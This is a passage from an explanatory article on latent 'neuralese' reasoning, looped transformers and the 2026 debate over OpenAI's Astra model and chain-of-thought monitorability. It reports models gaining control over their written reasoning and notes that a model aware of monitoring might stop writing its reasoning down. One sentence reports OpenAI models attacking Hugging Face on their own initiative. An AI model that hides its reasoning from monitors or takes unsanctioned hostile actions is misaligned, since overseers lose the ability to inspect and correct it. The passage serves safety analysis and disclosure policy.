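Some research systems from 2026 have vector memory, but they only partly match what AI 2027 described. *NextMem* (2026) stores an agent's factual memories as vectors that it can turn back into text. *Memorilla* (2026) encodes documents or past experience once, and a trained module then condenses the stored vectors into a few that the model reads alongside each new question. In a text adventure, an agent that added every turn to this store finished 37.5% of new games within three attempts, compared with 25.0% for the same agent when it could read its full history. *ElasticMem* (2026) lists several other latent memory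 systems, and a survey, *The Latent Space* (2026), argues that vectors are more compact than text and preserve details that text loses, such as spatial layout. NextMem and Memorilla mainly store things an agent has read or done, which also exist as text, whereas in AI 2027 copies of a frontier model leave each other thoughts that nobody wrote down.

### The doubters

In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a forum post responding to AI 2027, Lunt (2025) forecast that language models would still reason in text at the end of 2027. One reason was that recurrent models are hard to parallelize, which makes them hard to train and expensive to run. Lunt also expected language models to plateau, which had not happened by late 2026, but the argument about parallel training doesn't depend on a plateau. The method from Wang and colleagues has since weakened that argument, though they have demonstrated the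 method only at a billion parameters.

Latent feedback has also worked less well as models grow. In *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026), Coconut's average score dropped from 50.3% to 41.5% at 8 billion parameters, below that of written reasoning. The paper attributes the drop to larger models often using separate sets of vectors for reading and writing tokens, which makes a final vector a poor input. An adapter helped the paper's own method, and Zou's agents also use one, so this problem looks solvable. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) argues that there is a more basic tradeoff, because a model that keeps several paths open in a vector is bad at calculations that need one exact value.

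In early September 2026, just after the first reports about OpenAI's Astra, another forum post, *What is neuralese?*, still called the benefits theoretical. That slightly understated the research of the previous months, but the models studied were far smaller than frontier models.

### The request to keep reasoning readable

Laboratories also had a reason to forgo the efficiency gains. In July 2025, three months after AI 2027 was published, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) asked developers to treat readable reasoning as part of a model's safety. Its roughly 40 authors included Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, among them OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

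Korbak and colleagues gave two reasons why monitoring works. On hard tasks, the token bottleneck forces a standard model to write its reasoning down. On easier tasks, it often tends to do so anyway. A model could lose that tendency, for instance if it learned that it was being monitored, so the need to write reasoning down is the stronger protection, but latent reasoning removes it. They cited both Coconut and Geiping's looped model as designs that might not need to write down any of their reasoning.

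The paper suggested that developers "might consider" whether to go ahead with an architecture whose reasoning people can't monitor. If they released such a model, they should explain the decision in its system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. The paper set no limit on hidden reasoning and accepted that losing some monitorability could be worthwhile if this made models much better aligned. Its authors spoke for themselves, not their employers.

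How well such a request holds depends on how much efficiency laboratories give up by following it. A laboratory could probably forgo the 7% to 18% saving in training computation that SMELT attributes to looping without falling far behind. A threefold cut in running costs would be much harder to refuse, if the results from Zou's small agents carried over to frontier models.

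## OpenAI's Astra and the test of the forecast, September to December 2026

On September 1, 2026, six months before OpenBrain's breakthrough in AI 2027, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI's next model, Astra, used recurrent depth, running text through the same layers more than once before choosing the next token. An anonymous person who knew about Astra's development said the technique improved the model's performance. According to the report, it also meant that Astra and models like it would show less of their reasoning in readable text.

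Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X about four hours later. He wrote that he wanted to keep "confused reporting" from setting off a race towards models that nobody could monitor. He said the computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, had a depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4", its 2023 model. He added that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, for reasons unrelated to architecture.

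OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company said Astra probably marked the start of artificial general intelligence. In Astra's system card, OpenAI reported that the model was harder to monitor through its chain of thought (CoT) than its predecessor. Three days later, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind*, an essay on OpenAI's website, that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

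### What OpenAI confirmed

In his reply, Pachocki neither confirmed nor denied that Astra loops its layers. When Hashim's publication, Transformer, asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it back to the same post. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, reported that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible, which comes close to confirming that Astra uses it. According to Dong Jing's summary for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, the original article had also reported that OpenAI was limiting the number of loops to keep the chain of thought visible.

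A week after the release, Raschka still called the looping a rumour in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, though he thought it highly likely. He pointed out that an ordinary model with twice as many layers as GPT-4 would also fit Pachocki's description.

OpenAI's researchers were much clearer that Astra does not use neuralese. Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness there, said the belief that it does is false. Tomek Korbak, then also at OpenAI, had asked developers to protect readable reasoning in a 2025 paper he led. He wrote that this was not the day a frontier laboratory trained a "recurrent (or otherwise unmonitorable)" model at full scale, and that such a day would be one of the darkest in AI so far.

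Korbak presumably meant a model that passes its vectors from one token to the next, as Coconut does and as AI 2027 described, since he can't have meant recurrent depth if Astra has it. Much of the argument that week came from people using "recurrent" for both techniques.

### The alarm and the second thoughts

Before Pachocki replied, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He did not think Astra had stopped needing its chain of thought, and he inferred from the article that the amount of hidden reasoning was limited. He worried most that OpenAI would scale up the technique until a model did nearly all its reasoning in its hidden states.

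In July, several OpenAI models had attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Greenblatt was one of the outside researchers who investigated the attack, and the investigators relied heavily on the models' chains of thought to work out what had happened. He thought hidden reasoning would have badly undermined the investigation.

Thomas Larsen, a co-author of AI 2027, first called the report "very bad if true" and an example of events moving faster than the scenario, which had neuralese starting in March 2027. In 2025 the median forecast on a question about neuralese on the forecasting site Metaculus was June 2027. After Pachocki's post, Larsen changed his mind and wrote that it was "great news" because the increase in opaque serial depth seemed minor. He still wanted companies to go no further until they had much better tools for aligning models and reading their internals.

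Larsen's second reaction fits the evidence better. AI 2027's neuralese combines latent feedback with a memory in vectors, and nobody reported either for Astra.

But most of those alarmed were worried about the next model. Several experts told Kahn that they feared a precedent that other companies would follow and extend. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, wasn't too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective number of layers, but he feared it could lead gradually to models with a large number of loops. Daniel Kokotajlo thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low and urged him to get an industry-wide standard set up.

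### What "within a factor of two" allows

Opaque serial depth, the measure that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed at Google DeepMind, makes it possible to say what Pachocki's figure would rule out. The answer depends on which points in a computation count as readable. Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research accept a model's output as readable if it meets these conditions:

- The model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, such as text or code.
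- The developer hasn't added new outputs that have no human meaning.
- The developer hasn't changed the model so that it treats its words as a code for some other kind of data.

They also require that training not send its signal back through the output, as it does through Coconut's vectors, because this could reshape the output into something with no human meaning. Extra loops produce vectors instead of words, so everything in them counts as opaque.

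The models in this table are invented, but they show how the designs compare at 89 operations per layer, as in the earlier 100-layer example:

| Model | Calculation | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 100 layers | 100 × 89 | 8,900 |
| Looped, 50 layers run twice | 50 × 2 × 89 | 8,900 |
| Looped, 100 layers run twice | 100 × 2 × 89 | 17,800 |
| Looped, 100 layers run 32 times | 100 × 32 × 89 | 284,800 |
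| Latent feedback, 100 layers, 1,000 vectors in a row | 100 × 1,000 × 89 | 8,900,000 |

Looping doesn't necessarily make a model deeper. The 50-layer model that runs twice is as deep as the ordinary one, and the 100-layer model that runs twice is as deep as an ordinary 200-layer model. If GPT-4 resembled the model in the first row, Pachocki's figure would be consistent with any of the first three designs but not with 32 loops.

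The number would rule out a model with latent feedback only if he was counting across tokens, and he wrote of the depth of "the computation graph" without saying where the graph starts and ends. Such a model has a depth of only 8,900 in any single pass, and reaches 8.9 million over a chain of 1,000 passes. So the evidence that Astra has no latent feedback comes more from what Carroll and Korbak said than from the number.

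Pachocki's figure is also relative to GPT-4, whose architecture OpenAI never published. Safety researchers at Redwood have computed depths for open models and would be surprised if any closed model exceeded about 34,000, twice the highest depth they computed. That is an educated guess, and Pachocki's figure can't be used to check it.

Twice GPT-4's depth is far less than a 1,000-fold increase, but depth has grown so slowly that Redwood Research equates one doubling with years of ordinary scaling. However, more than three years passed between GPT-4 and Astra, so ordinary growth could explain part of any increase.

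Depth also limits only how many steps a model can take one after another. A better-trained model can get more done in the same number of steps, and a larger one can do more work in parallel in each step. So Pachocki could be right about Astra's depth even if the model had become far better at reasoning without writing anything down.

### Thirty minutes without writing anything down

Researchers can measure that ability directly by making a model answer problems with no chain of thought. They express the result as a time horizon. A model with a five-minute horizon solves about half of the problems that take a skilled person five minutes. *Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) estimates frontier models' horizons, which have been doubling roughly every year.

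The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, made the same kind of measurement on Astra using maths problems. It found a horizon of about 30 minutes, by far the highest of any GPT model. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, would have expected 5 to 9 minutes based on Astra's general ability. The measured horizon is 3.3 to 6 times that long, which puts Astra 1.7 to 2.6 years ahead of the trend if horizons double every year.

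The estimate may be too high. AISI had little time for the test and warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems, or very similar ones, in training. A model can give a memorized answer without working it out. Outside researchers can't easily check the estimate because OpenAI has not released a version of Astra that answers without reasoning.

A task that takes a person 30 minutes also doesn't necessarily require a model to take 30 minutes' worth of consecutive steps. The model may instantly recall a theorem that a person would need ten minutes to derive, and it can try several approaches in parallel. A model could therefore have a long horizon with only modest depth. For the same reason, its horizon on maths problems may be a poor guide to its performance on tasks with long chains of decisions, such as planning and carrying out a cyberattack. AISI did not complete its tests of how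 easily people could monitor Astra when it was working as an agent.

### The dispute over the cause

Korbak wrote that OpenAI believed Astra's monitorability fell because of a jump in intelligence, not because of its architecture or direct training pressure on its chain of thought. He had been investigating why Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought. That control had increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with OpenAI's earlier models. Across several generations of models, it had also risen with the ability to reason without writing.

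In his essay Pachocki gave three reasons:

- Models now mix reasoning with talking to people, other AIs and tools. Developers have to supervise much of that communication, which makes it hard to keep training pressure away from the reasoning itself.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it.
- Better pretraining makes them much smarter before they have written a word.

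Raschka also doubts that looping explains much of the drop in Astra's token use. Astra needs fewer tokens than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to reach the same accuracy, but a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. He compared Sol with its smaller sibling, Luna, which uses 80% more tokens for similar results, and argued that nobody worries that Sol is correspondingly harder to interpret. This is a good reason not to treat short reasoning as a sign of looping. Shorter reasoning could still weaken oversight, whatever its cause, because a monitor has less text to read.

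Mowshowitz accepts that capability explains much of the decline but doubts that it explains all of it. The drop was larger than past trends would suggest, and as far as he could tell nobody had predicted it. In March OpenAI had published research in which reinforcement learning made models less able to control their chains of thought, but in Astra it had the opposite effect, so something else had probably changed. He suggested that, besides looping, the cause might be that OpenAI had accidentally trained on the chain of thought, or that newer training data contained many descriptions of laboratories monitoring their models' reasoning.

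He also thought people should hope that OpenAI was wrong. A company can remove a harmful loop or fix a training mistake, but if intelligence alone makes models harder to monitor, the company can only solve the problem by making them less intelligent.

Redwood Research similarly said that the cause was unclear but that the public facts were consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. Those facts are also consistent with OpenAI's account. To distinguish between the two explanations, someone would have to compare versions of the same model trained with and without looping, and only OpenAI could do that with Astra.

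### What OpenAI found in November

On November 10 OpenAI published a broader study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), with Pachocki and Korbak among its authors. As proxies for monitorability, it looked at how well a model reasons without a chain of thought and how well the model can control what its chain of thought contains. A high score on either is bad for monitoring.

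Reasoning without writing improved as the model's perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in ordinary text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. Lowering perplexity is the main aim of pretraining. The connection makes sense because people often write down an answer without the working, and to predict that answer, a model has to work it out in a single pass.

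Some changes to the architecture also improved reasoning without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the chain of thought. OpenAI called both measures imperfect but concluded that as its models became more intelligent, they would become harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

This supports Pachocki's claim that monitorability would fall without any change of architecture. It is also consistent with worries about the architecture, because if Astra loops only a little, looping may have contributed little to the decline, and more looping could still reduce monitorability much further.

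Later evidence pointed the same way. On December 2, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported, based on AISI's tests of unreleased models, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Three days later, the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collected evidence that models with lower perplexity consistently reason better without a chain of thought.

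These results complicate the case for banning neuralese to protect monitoring. Every laboratory tries to lower perplexity, and neither a ban on latent feedback nor a cap on loops would remove the incentive to do so. But either rule would still prevent the much larger jump in the last row of the table.

### Disclosure and limits

People on both sides of the September argument were guessing about a model whose design they couldn't see. Dean W. Ball, who rejected the claim that OpenAI was using neuralese, compared the dispute to arguing online about a public company's finances, which people would normally check in its audited accounts. Constantin (2026) noted in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki himself had co-written the 2025 paper asking developers to report on monitorability.

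On September 10 Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) set out what such reporting could look like. It asks companies to do three things:

- Report the opaque serial depth of their models, with outside verification.
- Share evidence, for instance every six months, of how monitorability varies with architecture and training, and let outside experts review the full results and run their own tests.
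- Publish a policy on which architectures they consider risky, what evidence would show that one was safe, and how they would trade performance against monitorability.

The proposal covers every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes a company uses only internally. An outsider would then hear about a risky design before it became a product the company was reluctant to withdraw.

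The verifiers could interview employees instead of inspecting the architecture, and employees would also have a way to report false claims to them. A company could give its model's depth as a multiple of an open model's, calculated by the same method. If Pachocki had said that Astra was 1.5 times as deep as a particular open model, anyone could have worked out Astra's depth, and OpenAI would have revealed little about how it built the model.

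Redwood Research acknowledges that depth is an incomplete measure, because agents that share parts of the stored vectors that attention uses might exchange hidden thoughts while adding very little depth. The proposal therefore also asks companies to say whether their agents communicate or keep shared memories in vectors, as the copies of Agent-3 do in AI 2027. Companies could also report whether a new method improves a model's reasoning without a chain of thought by more than its effect on general ability would predict. That could catch changes in training that don't change depth.

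The proposal sets no maximum depth. OpenAI came closer to setting one in Astra's system card, where it wrote that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model stays aligned in new situations. It didn't say what the limit was, so nobody outside the company could tell if a later model crossed it.

Several OpenAI researchers wanted rules that would bind their competitors too. Korbak hoped that frontier laboratories would jointly commit never to train a recurrent model at full scale, and Carroll called for shared bounds on monitorability. Pachocki went further in his essay and proposed mandatory safety standards that outside auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce. In a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarised Pachocki's position as a promise that OpenAI would hold back further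 scaling unilaterally if necessary, and a warning that it could not solve the problem alone.

OpenAI has since published the relationship between its models' perplexity and their time horizons without a chain of thought, according to draganover, who asks every other frontier laboratory to do the same. Anthropic has also published perplexity scores. With both the relationship and the scores, outsiders could estimate how much a model can do without writing its reasoning down, and notice when a new model does far better than its perplexity would predict.
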